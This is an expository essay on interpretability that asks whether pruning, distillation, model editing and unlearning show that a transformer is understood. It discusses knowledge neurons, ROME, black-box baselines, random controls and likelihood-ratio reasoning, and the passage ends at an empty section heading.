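# Pruning, distillation and editing as evidence that a model is understood

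## What pruning, distillation, editing and unlearning do to a model

Pruning, distillation, model editing and unlearning all start from a trained neural network. Pruning removes some of the network's parts. Distillation trains a second network, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the first one's outputs. Model editing changes the answer a network gives about a chosen fact, and unlearning makes it lose a body of knowledge. Engineers use these methods because small models cost less to run, facts go out of date, and privacy law can require a company to delete someone's data.

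Researchers also use the same changes as evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. To support a claim about what some part of a network does, they often alter that part and show that the expected result follows. But many such changes also work for people who have no theory of what the part does.

### The parts of a transformer

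Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The president of Mexico is", a good model puts most of the probability on the right name.

Inside the network, each token position has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

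$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream after the previous layer, Attn is the layer's attention block and MLP is its multi-layer perceptron. Each block only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the initial encoding and every block's contribution. A researcher can remove one contribution and see how the output changes, though the later blocks then receive different input and may compute something different.

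An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every position a set of proportions over itself and the positions before it,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are two different projections of the stream and $d$ is their dimension. The head mixes a third projection in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. In the Mexico example, a head working at the position of "is" might take most of its mixture from "Mexico" and so bring information about the country forward. An MLP block cannot do this. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, heads draw on all the positions up to the current one, while an MLP works on the current position alone.

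The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to one with more entries, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function (setting negative numbers to zero, for example), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original size. Each entry of the larger vector is a neuron, and the matching column of $W_2$ is what that neuron adds to the stream when it is active. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly moves information around and MLPs often retrieve facts. Much of the editing literature depends on this division, and many edits change $W_2$. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

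The matrices are weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The vectors, attention proportions and neuron values are activations, which the network computes anew each time. Researchers tend to look for a fact in the activations and then change the weights. Causal tracing, for instance, finds influential sites by restoring activations in a deliberately corrupted run. Ablation replaces a component's activations with zeros or an average during a run but leaves the weights unchanged, while pruning removes the component permanently.

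### Making a model smaller: pruning and distillation

The simplest kind of pruning, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. If a row of weights is 0.8, −0.02, 0.3 and 0.01, it might delete −0.02 and 0.01 and keep the other two. The share of weights removed, here 50%, is called the sparsity. Structured pruning removes whole units. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) defines sparsity in an ordinary transformer as the fraction of attention heads and MLP channels removed, where a channel is a neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights.

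The measure is size against loss. For language models, researchers usually report the loss as perplexity on ordinary text,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among 28 equally likely tokens. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) gives figures for OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights and an unpruned perplexity of 27.60 on Wikipedia text:

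| Method | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 200.3 | 3,855 | 6,513 |
| SparseGPT | 36.98 | 233.6 | 6,987 |
| ETAPS | 30.79 | 42.85 | 79.84 |

SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to change each layer's output as little as possible, and at 50% sparsity this makes it much better than magnitude pruning. At 90%, both methods ruin the model, and magnitude pruning, though cruder, does slightly better. A model pruned to 90% with ETAPS, the gradual method that the paper introduces, is still usable, though its perplexity is nearly three times the original. So a report that a model "survived" pruning means little unless it gives the sparsity, and a ranking of two methods at one sparsity may not hold at another.

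Perplexity is an average over text, so a model could keep a good average while losing a particular ability. Pruning papers therefore include tests of reasoning and reading. Many also use recovery training, which trains the pruned network further to regain lost performance. The final score then depends on both what was removed and the recovery training, and it can be hard to tell how much each contributed.

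Distillation reaches a smaller model by another road. A student network trains on the output probabilities of a teacher. If the teacher gives 90% to one name after "The president of Mexico is", 6% to another and the rest to scattered alternatives, the student learns to reproduce that whole spread, typically by minimising

$$\sum_y p_T(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_T(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the student's probabilities $p_S$ equal the teacher's $p_T$ for every possible next token $y$. The measure is again size against loss, sometimes with a count of how often student and teacher agree. Nothing in this objective refers to the inside of either network, so a student may match its teacher closely and compute the answer in some other way.

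A smaller network is not necessarily easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, noted that distillation had not readily brought image classifiers trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and that the compressed networks were in no meaningful sense understandable to people, even for the far easier task of recognising handwritten digits.

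### Changing what a model knows: editing, updating and unlearning

Model editing aims at a single fact. Suppose a model still names the previous president when someone asks who leads Mexico. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses this case to explain the standard measures. Reliability is success on the edited question itself: the model now answers "Claudia Sheinbaum". Generality is success on paraphrases such as "Who currently leads Mexico?". Locality covers damage to unrelated knowledge, and it is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model $f^*$ and the original $f$ agree:

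$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{|X^{\text{loc}}|}\sum_{x \in X^{\text{loc}}} \mathbb{1}\left[f^*(x) = f(x)\right]$$

Locality tests compare the edited model's answers with the original model's answers, not with the correct ones. If the original model was wrong about the president of Peru, an edit about Mexico gets a perfect locality score by leaving that error unchanged.

An edit can be very small. In the editing method ROME, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the whole change is one matrix of rank one added to a single $W_2$. A matrix like that has the form $uv^\top$, and for neuron activations $a$ the edited block outputs

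$$(W_2 + uv^\top)\,a = W_2\,a + u\,(v^\top a).$$

The block therefore adds the vector $u$ in proportion to how closely the activations line up with $v$. If the activations for "Mexico" line up with $v$ and those for other subjects mostly do not, the edit has little effect on other subjects.

Continual updating means editing a model many times. A model might need an edit whenever someone new takes office, and after the thousandth edit its owner wants to know whether the first still holds and whether the model can still do arithmetic. *KLOD* (2026) therefore runs its tests only after the whole sequence of edits. Besides the three editing measures, it has a fourth, capability, which averages scores on school mathematics, academic multiple-choice questions, open question answering, sentiment classification and translation. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026)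 also compares general abilities before and after editing. There are trade-offs between the measures, since an unedited model would have perfect locality but almost no reliability. *KLOD* reports the mean of its four scores only as a descriptive summary.

The word "unlearning" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to keep as the only one, there is a training set $D$ and a precisely specified part of it, the forget set $F$. The remaining data $R = D \setminus F$ is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if the changed model $\Theta'$ is close to a model $\Theta_R$ that someone trained from scratch on $R$ alone:

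$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that the randomness of training produces, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. *BLUR* (2025) explains that exact unlearning is impractical for large language models because it requires retraining on nearly all the data or keeping many models trained on separate pieces of it.

Interpretability work mostly has a looser aim, which Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* as removing specific knowledge while preserving every other capability. The forget set then lists examples whose content should be removed, and the retain set lists examples whose content should stay. The boundary between them is partly a matter of choice. If a model is made to forget that Paris is the capital of France, an example from Yoon and colleagues, someone has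 to decide whether it should also be unable to say that the Eiffel Tower stands in the French capital.

The usual measure of unlearning is a drop in performance on the forget set with little or no drop on the retain set. The retain side is harder to test. Peleg and colleagues point out that testing the forget side requires many wordings of the same few facts, while the retain side includes every other fact the model holds, and a test can cover only a small fraction of those. Benchmarks also differ in what they measure. TOFU, in its original form, compares how much probability the unlearned model and a retrained one each give to correct answers relative to wrong ones. WMDP has no retrained model for comparison. It counts wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, so in the view of Yoon and colleagues it measures the suppression of a capability.

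A model can score low on the forget set without having forgotten the subject, for example by refusing every question about it. Researchers therefore use a relearning test, in which they give the unlearned model a little further training and check whether the knowledge returns. If it does, it was probably still in the weights. *BLUR* cites several studies in which the knowledge returned, even when the new training data was only loosely related to the questions.

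### Where, how, and what a change will do

None of these measures assesses whether anyone understands the model, and it is not obvious what such understanding would be. Having all the weights is not enough. Lillicrap and Kording observed that researchers have a complete description of a trained image classifier, down to each elementary operation, and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that a language model could be written out correctly as one huge mathematical function without explaining why it behaves as it does in a given context. On this view, a mechanistic explanation has to identify the model's parts, their causal interactions, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour.

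People who say they understand part of a network may be claiming any of three things. They may know where something is stored, such as which weights in which layer hold the fact about Mexico's president. They may know how the network computes the answer, such as by having one attention head move information about the country to a later position, where certain neurons add a vector that makes the president's name more likely. Or they may be able to predict what a change will do, for example that deleting those neurons will stop the model from naming Mexico's president but not its capital.

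In the philosophy of science, *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) distinguishes decomposition, which breaks a mechanism into parts and operations, from localization, which matches the operations to the parts. A full account of how a network works is a more ambitious aim. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe it as a complete specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. This definition ties knowing how a network works to predicting what it will do, though someone can have one without the other.

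A well-known study of a microprocessor illustrates how researchers can find which part a behavior depends on without learning how that part works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, as a neuroscientist might study a brain. They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, which could lead a naive investigator to conclude that a particular transistor was dedicated to Donkey Kong. Donkey Kong does fail to start without that transistor, but engineers know exactly how this chip works, and none of its transistors is dedicated to Donkey Kong. The transistors make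 up simple devices such as adders, which one game happens to need in circumstances where the others do not.

A pruned model's loss can be predicted without knowing where or how the model carries out its computations. In *P² Law*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) pruned models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families by several common methods and gave them recovery training. They found a formula that predicts the resulting loss from the model's size and loss before pruning, the share removed, and the amount of recovery training. The formula also works for larger models and higher pruning rates than those used to fit it. It uses no information about what any head or neuron does. However, it predicts only an average, so it can't identify which facts the pruned model has lost.

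A researcher can correctly describe how a model produces a behaviour and still wrongly predict what removing that mechanism will do. Large networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. If the researcher removes one pathway, another may compensate and leave the behaviour intact. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests does not automatically provide a reliable way to control the behaviour.

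### Black-box baselines and random controls

An informed method, which uses a mechanistic account or a localization to choose what to change, may succeed for reasons unrelated to that account or localization. Two comparisons help to tell whether it did.

A black-box baseline is a method that attempts the same change as an informed method, but with no account of the mechanism. The term "black box" is used in different ways. Bereska and Gavves apply it to analysis through inputs and outputs, while Barez and colleagues include safety fine-tuning, on the ground that it neither inspects nor manipulates activations. For judging an informed method, a baseline counts as black-box if nobody had to say what any part of the network does. Magnitude pruning qualifies even though it reads every weight, because it uses only the weights' numerical values.

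Fine-tuning, which is simply further training on chosen examples, counts for the same reason. To update the Mexico fact by fine-tuning, an engineer supplies sentences with the new name and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

for each weight $w$, where $L$ is the loss on those sentences and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\partial L/\partial w$ is certainly information about the inside of the network: it gives the direction in which to nudge each weight. But the engineer obtains it by a mechanical calculation that would run identically on a network nobody had ever studied. If fine-tuning does as well as an informed edit on reliability, paraphrases and locality, then whatever the account's merits, the edit did not need it.

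A random control applies the same change to the same number of components or weights, chosen at random. Suppose an account names ten heads as responsible for a task, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 40 points. If ablating ten random heads lowers it by 35 points, the first result is weak evidence for the account. In their proposed standard for causal claims, Barez and colleagues ask researchers to compare the damage from removing the named components with the damage from removing random ones of matched size. They also complain that many papers omit obvious baselines.

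There is good reason to doubt accounts that have not been tested this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper demonstrates a similar problem using BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. A simple classifier reading the network's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews could still tell positive from negative with nontrivial accuracy, although the network had learned nothing. The paper recommends routinely running the same analysis on a randomised network. This checks the procedure that produced the account, whereas a random control checks a change made to the model based on that account.

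An informed method can beat its random control without beating fine-tuning, or the reverse. If editing the named block works far better than editing a random block, the location matters. Fine-tuning may still do just as well, in which case the localization was right but unnecessary for the job. If an informed method beats fine-tuning but only ties with its random control, the location is irrelevant, and the advantage probably comes from the form of the edit, perhaps its small size. A paper that reports only that its edit succeeded leaves all of these possibilities open, so readers can't tell how much the success supports the account that guided the edit.

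## The view that a successful change is evidence of understanding

Many interpretability researchers count a successful change as good evidence, because observation alone can mislead. Suppose a neuron becomes active whenever a text mentions Mexico. It may help the model name Mexico's president, or it may respond to Spanish-speaking countries in general and have no effect on that answer. A researcher can check by switching the neuron off. If the model can no longer name the president but otherwise behaves as before, the guess that the neuron helps produce the name has passed a test it could have failed.

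Anthropic's 2024 announcement *Golden Gate Claude* contains a short statement of this reasoning. Its researchers had found a combination of neurons in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its activation, the model brought the bridge into most of its answers, including ones that had nothing to do with it. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic wrote that being able to find and alter such combinations made it "more confident that we're beginning to understand how large language models really work". The change was imprecise, but it showed that these neurons had the kind of influence that the interpretation implied.

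Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its findings by what people can do with them, such as repairing a model in a way that nobody would otherwise have tried. They say a working application is evidence that a finding reflects "genuine model behavior rather than artifacts of a particular analysis". An artifact like the sentiment signal in an untrained BERT should not help anyone repair a real model.

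### The four-step inference

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe an idealised pattern that many interpretability studies follow:

1. Researchers use some heuristic to pick a candidate location, which they suspect is responsible for a behaviour.
2. They run the model on a set of inputs and collect its activations.
3. They edit the activations at the candidate location and let the model produce new outputs.
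4. If the behaviour changes as they expected, they count this as support for the localization.

Researchers may edit a model so that it acts as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, and then infer that the part they edited encodes the Eiffel Tower. The editing method ROME and inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads to make answers more truthful, both fit this common pattern. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists fourteen works that checked a localization by editing, and calls the check reasonable but incomplete on its own.

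How much support step four gives depends on how likely the edit was to succeed anyway. If $L$ means that the localization is right and $S$ that the edit succeeds, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(L \mid S)}{P(\text{not } L \mid S)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(S \mid L)}{P(S \mid \text{not } L)}.$$

If such an edit works 90% of the time at the right location and 10% of the time elsewhere, a success multiplies the odds in favour of the localization by nine, but if it works 90% of the time everywhere, a success doesn't change the odds. People who treat success as evidence of understanding assume something closer to the first case. This is a natural assumption, because very few arbitrary changes to a handful of neurons would make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome without altering the rest of its geography.

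### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), is an early example of the pattern. They started from the hypothesis that MLP blocks work as memories. Under this hypothesis, the first matrix of a block compares the input with a set of keys, each neuron's activation measures how well one key matches, and the second matrix adds the vector stored under that key. They studied BERT, whose 12 layers contain 36,864 such neurons, using fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

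To find the neurons behind a fact, they gave each neuron a score:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation, and $P(x)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the researchers hold the neuron at the value $x$. For each sentence they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum. Some of these might respond to grammar or to particular words, so they repeated the search with about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that turned up for most wordings. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared almost none.

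Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they instead chose neurons only for being highly active, suppressing them lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%.

The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral above equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, which is how far the probability of the correct answer falls when that neuron alone is switched off. The search therefore selected neurons largely for the effect that the suppression test later measured. The amplification result does not follow from the selection in this way, and neither does the result of a check on web text. In that check, the neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned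 both halves of a fact (with the answer masked) and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first half.

Dai and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts. In the second matrix, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from each knowledge neuron's stored vector and added eight times the new answer's. The model dropped its old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the intended new one in 34.4%. When they applied the same operation to equally many random neurons, the rates were 4.7% and 0%. This control shows that the location mattered for this edit. However, about two thirds of the edits failed, and the experiment didn't compare the method with fine-tuning.

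They also tried to erase whole categories of personal information by zeroing the stored vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each category. Perplexity on the erased category should rise, while perplexity on other facts should stay put:

| Erased category | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
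| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | +10.1% |

The side effects are small next to the intended ones. But where perplexity was already 1,450 or 2,279, the model could hardly predict the answers before the erasure, and its predictions worsened least for citizenship, which it had predicted best. The erasures also lacked a random control. Dai and colleagues called the case studies a proof of concept. They concluded that changing the neurons' activations changes how strongly the model expresses a fact, and that knowledge neurons are a promising means of erasing unwanted knowledge. They left open how the neurons interact and whether a model can reason with what the neurons store.

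Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, observed that the thesis seemed plausible because such edits succeeded, and examined how successful they were. An earlier evaluation on two other sets of facts had found that knowledge-neuron edits produced the desired answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. Using the same search, Niu and colleagues also found neurons for grammar, including one for the plural words "these" and "those". Suppressing it made plural words less likely, but also affected "scattered", which tends to accompany plural nouns but can go with a singular one. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a right and a wrong form. They concluded that MLPs store patterns of word use, which do not amount to knowledge.

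Niu and colleagues still share the central premise of the approach they criticize. They take the poor control that knowledge neurons give as a sign that the present account is too simple, and they expect a fuller mechanistic account, one that includes attention, to bring better control.

Suppression can also fail because the model has a backup. For some facts, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one alone had little effect, but suppressing both sharply lowered the probability of the right answer. The paper attributes this to both neurons storing the same knowledge. Backups like these mean that an account can be right even when suppression fails, but they also make the account harder to refute unless its proponents name the backups before they run the test.

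### Control and unlearning as scores

If control is evidence of understanding, researchers can use it to rank interpretability methods. Such methods are otherwise hard to compare, because one produces a list of words, another a classifier's prediction, and a third a set of labelled features. Some researchers therefore regard intervention as a basic goal of interpretability and want systematic tests of how well each method controls a model's output, rather than a few striking examples. A 2024 comparison of this kind found that the interventions worked less well than simple prompting. Orgad and colleagues cite a later benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

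These results are awkward for the view. Someone who treats good control of a model as evidence for an account of its mechanism can't dismiss poor control as irrelevant, even though a correct account may be of little use for controlling the model.

Another proposal is to evaluate interpretability methods with the scores used in unlearning. A researcher uses a method to find the components behind some ability, such as writing computer code, then removes them and measures the loss on that ability and on everything else. The wider the gap between the two losses, the better the method has isolated the ability. The time the model takes to relearn the ability can serve as a further score. The scores are most informative about the localization when the removal is crude, such as setting activations to zero. Training directly on the forget and retain sets could produce a high score by making the model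 recognise the forget set and answer it with noise.

### The argument from compression

A separate argument, which applies to pruning more than to editing, comes from information theory. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's hypothesis that "comprehension is compression". Data has a shorter description if and only if it has some regularity. For example, the phrase "the first thousand even numbers" describes all thousand of them, but a thousand random numbers have to be listed in full.

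Someone who finds a description at least 11 bits shorter than the string it describes has almost certainly found a regularity, since luck is an unlikely explanation. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ descriptions that are at least 11 bits shorter, so in any language fixed beforehand, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much.

An explanation of a neural network has to describe its behaviour. Suppose a researcher removes 134 of a model's 144 attention heads and it still chooses correctly between "he" and "she". The researcher has learned that the model doesn't need those 134 heads for this choice, and the remaining ten are a shorter description of how it chooses. In this sense the pruned model is partly explained, although nobody yet knows what the ten heads do.

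Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this idea into a formal measure. They split the length of a description into two terms:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = \underbrace{L(\text{explanation})}_{\text{complexity}} + \underbrace{L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})}_{\text{faithfulness}}$$

The second term measures how much correction the explanation needs to match the model. "The model always outputs 'he'" is a very short explanation, but it needs a long list of corrections. Gauderis and colleagues propose looking for the simplest explanation whose errors stay below a chosen limit.

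An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match the model's own. On this view, an explanation needs both, so it must be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers. A pruned network keeps some of the original components, so it has a better claim to explanatory faithfulness than a student network that has only learned to copy the outputs.

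The argument must define "short" carefully. Counting the remaining weights is an unreliable measure. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store an entire body of text as a string of bits in a single weight. The description must also be short for a person, and the compressed image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording discussed were still unreadable. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the reader, and prove that compressing a model's structure yields shorter human explanations only under a further condition.

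There is some evidence that shorter descriptions of a model are also easier to understand. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) uses description length to compare sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. In several of its examples, the shortest description had more intuitive features. The paper also cites work on compact proofs, in which a better understanding of a model led to shorter proofs about its performance.

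*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) connects compression with editing. Its method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, and favours sums in which each input needs few parts. The parts an input does not need must be removable in any combination, so training includes an adversarial search for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and then reduces that damage. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, then used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the part of its computation involved in predicting emotions.

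This edit is presented as a proof of concept, in a model that is very small by current standards. Still, an edit made by hand is better evidence of understanding than one found by an optimiser, because a person has to work out the edit from an account of how the model works, whereas an optimiser searches for any change that produces the desired output.

### The argument from clean updates

An engineer who knows how a network stores its facts should be able to add a new one without damaging the others. A rank-one edit like ROME's adds $u(v^\top a)$ to a block's output for activations $a$, so the damage to an unrelated fact with activations $b$ is $u(v^\top b)$.

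In a block with three neurons, suppose Mexico has activations $a = (2, 1, 0)$ and Peru has $b = (0, 1, 2)$. An engineer who looks only at Mexico might choose $v = (0.4, 0.2, 0)$, which points in the same direction as $a$. Then $v^\top a = 1$ and $v^\top b = 0.2$, so the edit also applies a fifth of the Mexico update to Peru. An engineer who knows that the two countries share the second neuron can instead choose $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$. Then $v^\top a$ is still 1 but $v^\top b$ is 0, so the edit does not affect Peru.

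Orgad and colleagues make the practical version of this argument. Retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults, whereas finding the components responsible for a fault allows "surgical fixes while preserving other functionality". They concede that such fixes are not yet fully practical, but they can point to methods for editing facts, which researchers developed from the earlier account of MLPs as key-value memories.

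That history shows that the picture was fruitful, but not that it was right. In the example above, a program could also find the better $v$ from recorded activations, without anyone interpreting a neuron. A more demanding test is to predict what else an edit will damage. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) includes plans for edits with "predicted side effects" as well as verified outcomes. Correctly predicting that an edit about Mexico will disturb Peru but not Chile would be evidence of understanding that a good locality score cannot provide.

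### Advantages that understanding should bring

If understanding contributes to a successful change, informed methods should measurably outperform black-box baselines, for example by causing fewer side effects. Fine-tuning adjusts every weight that helps with the new examples, including weights that other abilities share, whereas an informed method can avoid the shared ones. Almost any method can reduce its side effects by making a weaker change, so a fair comparison holds the effect on the target equal. If fine-tuning lowers accuracy on a forbidden subject by 40 points and accuracy elsewhere by 5, an informed method should produce the same 40-point drop while lowering accuracy elsewhere by less than 5.

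An informed edit should also transfer better to new wordings. If the model answers every question about a fact from the same stored information, changing that information should change all the answers. A method that only ties one phrase to one answer should fail on other wordings. Simple paraphrases may be too easy a test, however. Niu and colleagues cite results in which editing methods scored about 90% on paraphrases but about 50% on consequences of the edited fact. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should now say that this person studied in Boston.

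Their own tests used synonyms and reversals. After a ROME edit, the language model GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still a dentist for "tooth pain". It also gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The synonym failure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit changed a stored fact. The reversal failure is less clear, because a network might store the two directions separately, in which case a correct account would predict it.

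Finally, removal should last. If a method has deleted the weights that held some knowledge, the model should regain that knowledge no faster in a relearning test than a model that never had it. A method that only blocks the route from the knowledge to the output leaves the knowledge in the model, where further training can quickly restore it. Lasting removal is hard to achieve because the localization must cover every copy of the knowledge, including any in backup neurons.

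## The view that success shows only that the method works

An edit can succeed without a correct account of the mechanism, because almost any edit of that kind might have worked. Sceptics who make this point accept that the edits change the model's answers, but doubt that the change supports the account behind the edit. Other researchers care less about this question. They think people should judge a tool by what it achieves, and that a tool that repairs a model is worth having even if nobody understands why it works.

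People often hold both views, but a sceptic may very much want to understand the model and object only that successful edits are poor evidence of understanding.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

An edit that changes a model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is from "Paris" to "Rome" may work equally well at many places in the network. Each block of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so a vector that makes "Rome" more likely can enter the stream at layer 10 or at layer 20 and reach the output either way. A successful edit at layer 10 therefore shows that layer 10 can affect the answer, but not that the model stores the tower's location there.

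The optimiser may also do most of the work. Many editing methods use an account only to choose a location. They then let gradient descent search for numbers that produce the desired answer, and this search has a lot of freedom. If someone changes a set of weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the score of an answer to prompt $i$ changes by roughly $g_i \cdot \Delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for that prompt. An edit that raises the new answer's score by $c$ and leaves the scores on $n-1$ other prompts alone has to satisfy

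$$g_1 \cdot \Delta = c, \qquad g_2 \cdot \Delta = 0, \quad \ldots, \quad g_n \cdot \Delta = 0.$$

These $n$ equations always have a solution if no gradient is a linear combination of the others, which is possible only with at least $n$ weights. One MLP matrix in a language model has millions of weights, while a locality test might have a thousand prompts. So in this approximation, almost any layer that influences the answer can be changed in a way that passes the whole test, even if that layer plays no part in storing the fact.

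The approximation fails for large changes, and a rank-one edit has less freedom than an edit to a whole matrix. An optimiser also can't tune the edit to prompts it isn't given. Success on new prompts is therefore harder to get by search alone, which makes it better evidence for the account.

### A worked example

The weight of a success depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of success if the account is right divided by the chance if it is wrong. Take some invented numbers. A researcher thinks an account is as likely to be right as wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. The edit succeeds 95% of the time if the account is right, and 90% of the time if it is wrong. After a success,

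$$\text{odds} = 1 \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 1.06, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{1.06}{1 + 1.06} \approx 51\%.$$

The researcher has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that the edit succeeds only 10% of the time if the account is wrong:

$$\text{odds} = 1 \times \frac{0.95}{0.10} = 9.5, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{9.5}{1 + 9.5} \approx 90\%.$$

The edit and its result are the same in both cases. A paper that reports a 95% success rate provides only the numerator of the fraction. Improving the method so that the edit always succeeded when the account was right would raise the 51% in the first case only to 53%.

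A long run of successes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the successes may all have the same cause. If fifty edits were independent evidence, fifty successes would multiply the odds by about 15 even in the first case. But if the account is wrong and the edits work because any middle layer will do, that reason applies to all fifty facts, so after the first few successes we should expect the rest.

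A random control estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio, but a handful of trials is not enough. If five random edits all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound), which would leave a likelihood ratio of only about 2. If fifty all fail, the bound falls to about 6%.

Random places may also be too easy a comparison. Researchers' heuristics for picking a location tend to find places that strongly influence the output, and an edit at an influential but wrong place may work more often than one at a random place. If the edit succeeds at 10% of random places but at 60% of places as influential as the named one, the ratio drops from 9.5 to about 1.6, and even odds become 61% rather than 90%. A good control therefore includes places that match the named one in influence.

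A black-box baseline instead estimates how often people get the desired result without any account of how the model works. It is the right comparison for a claim that understanding made the edit possible. Researchers, including Wang and Veitch, have since measured both figures for several well-known methods.

### Failed edits

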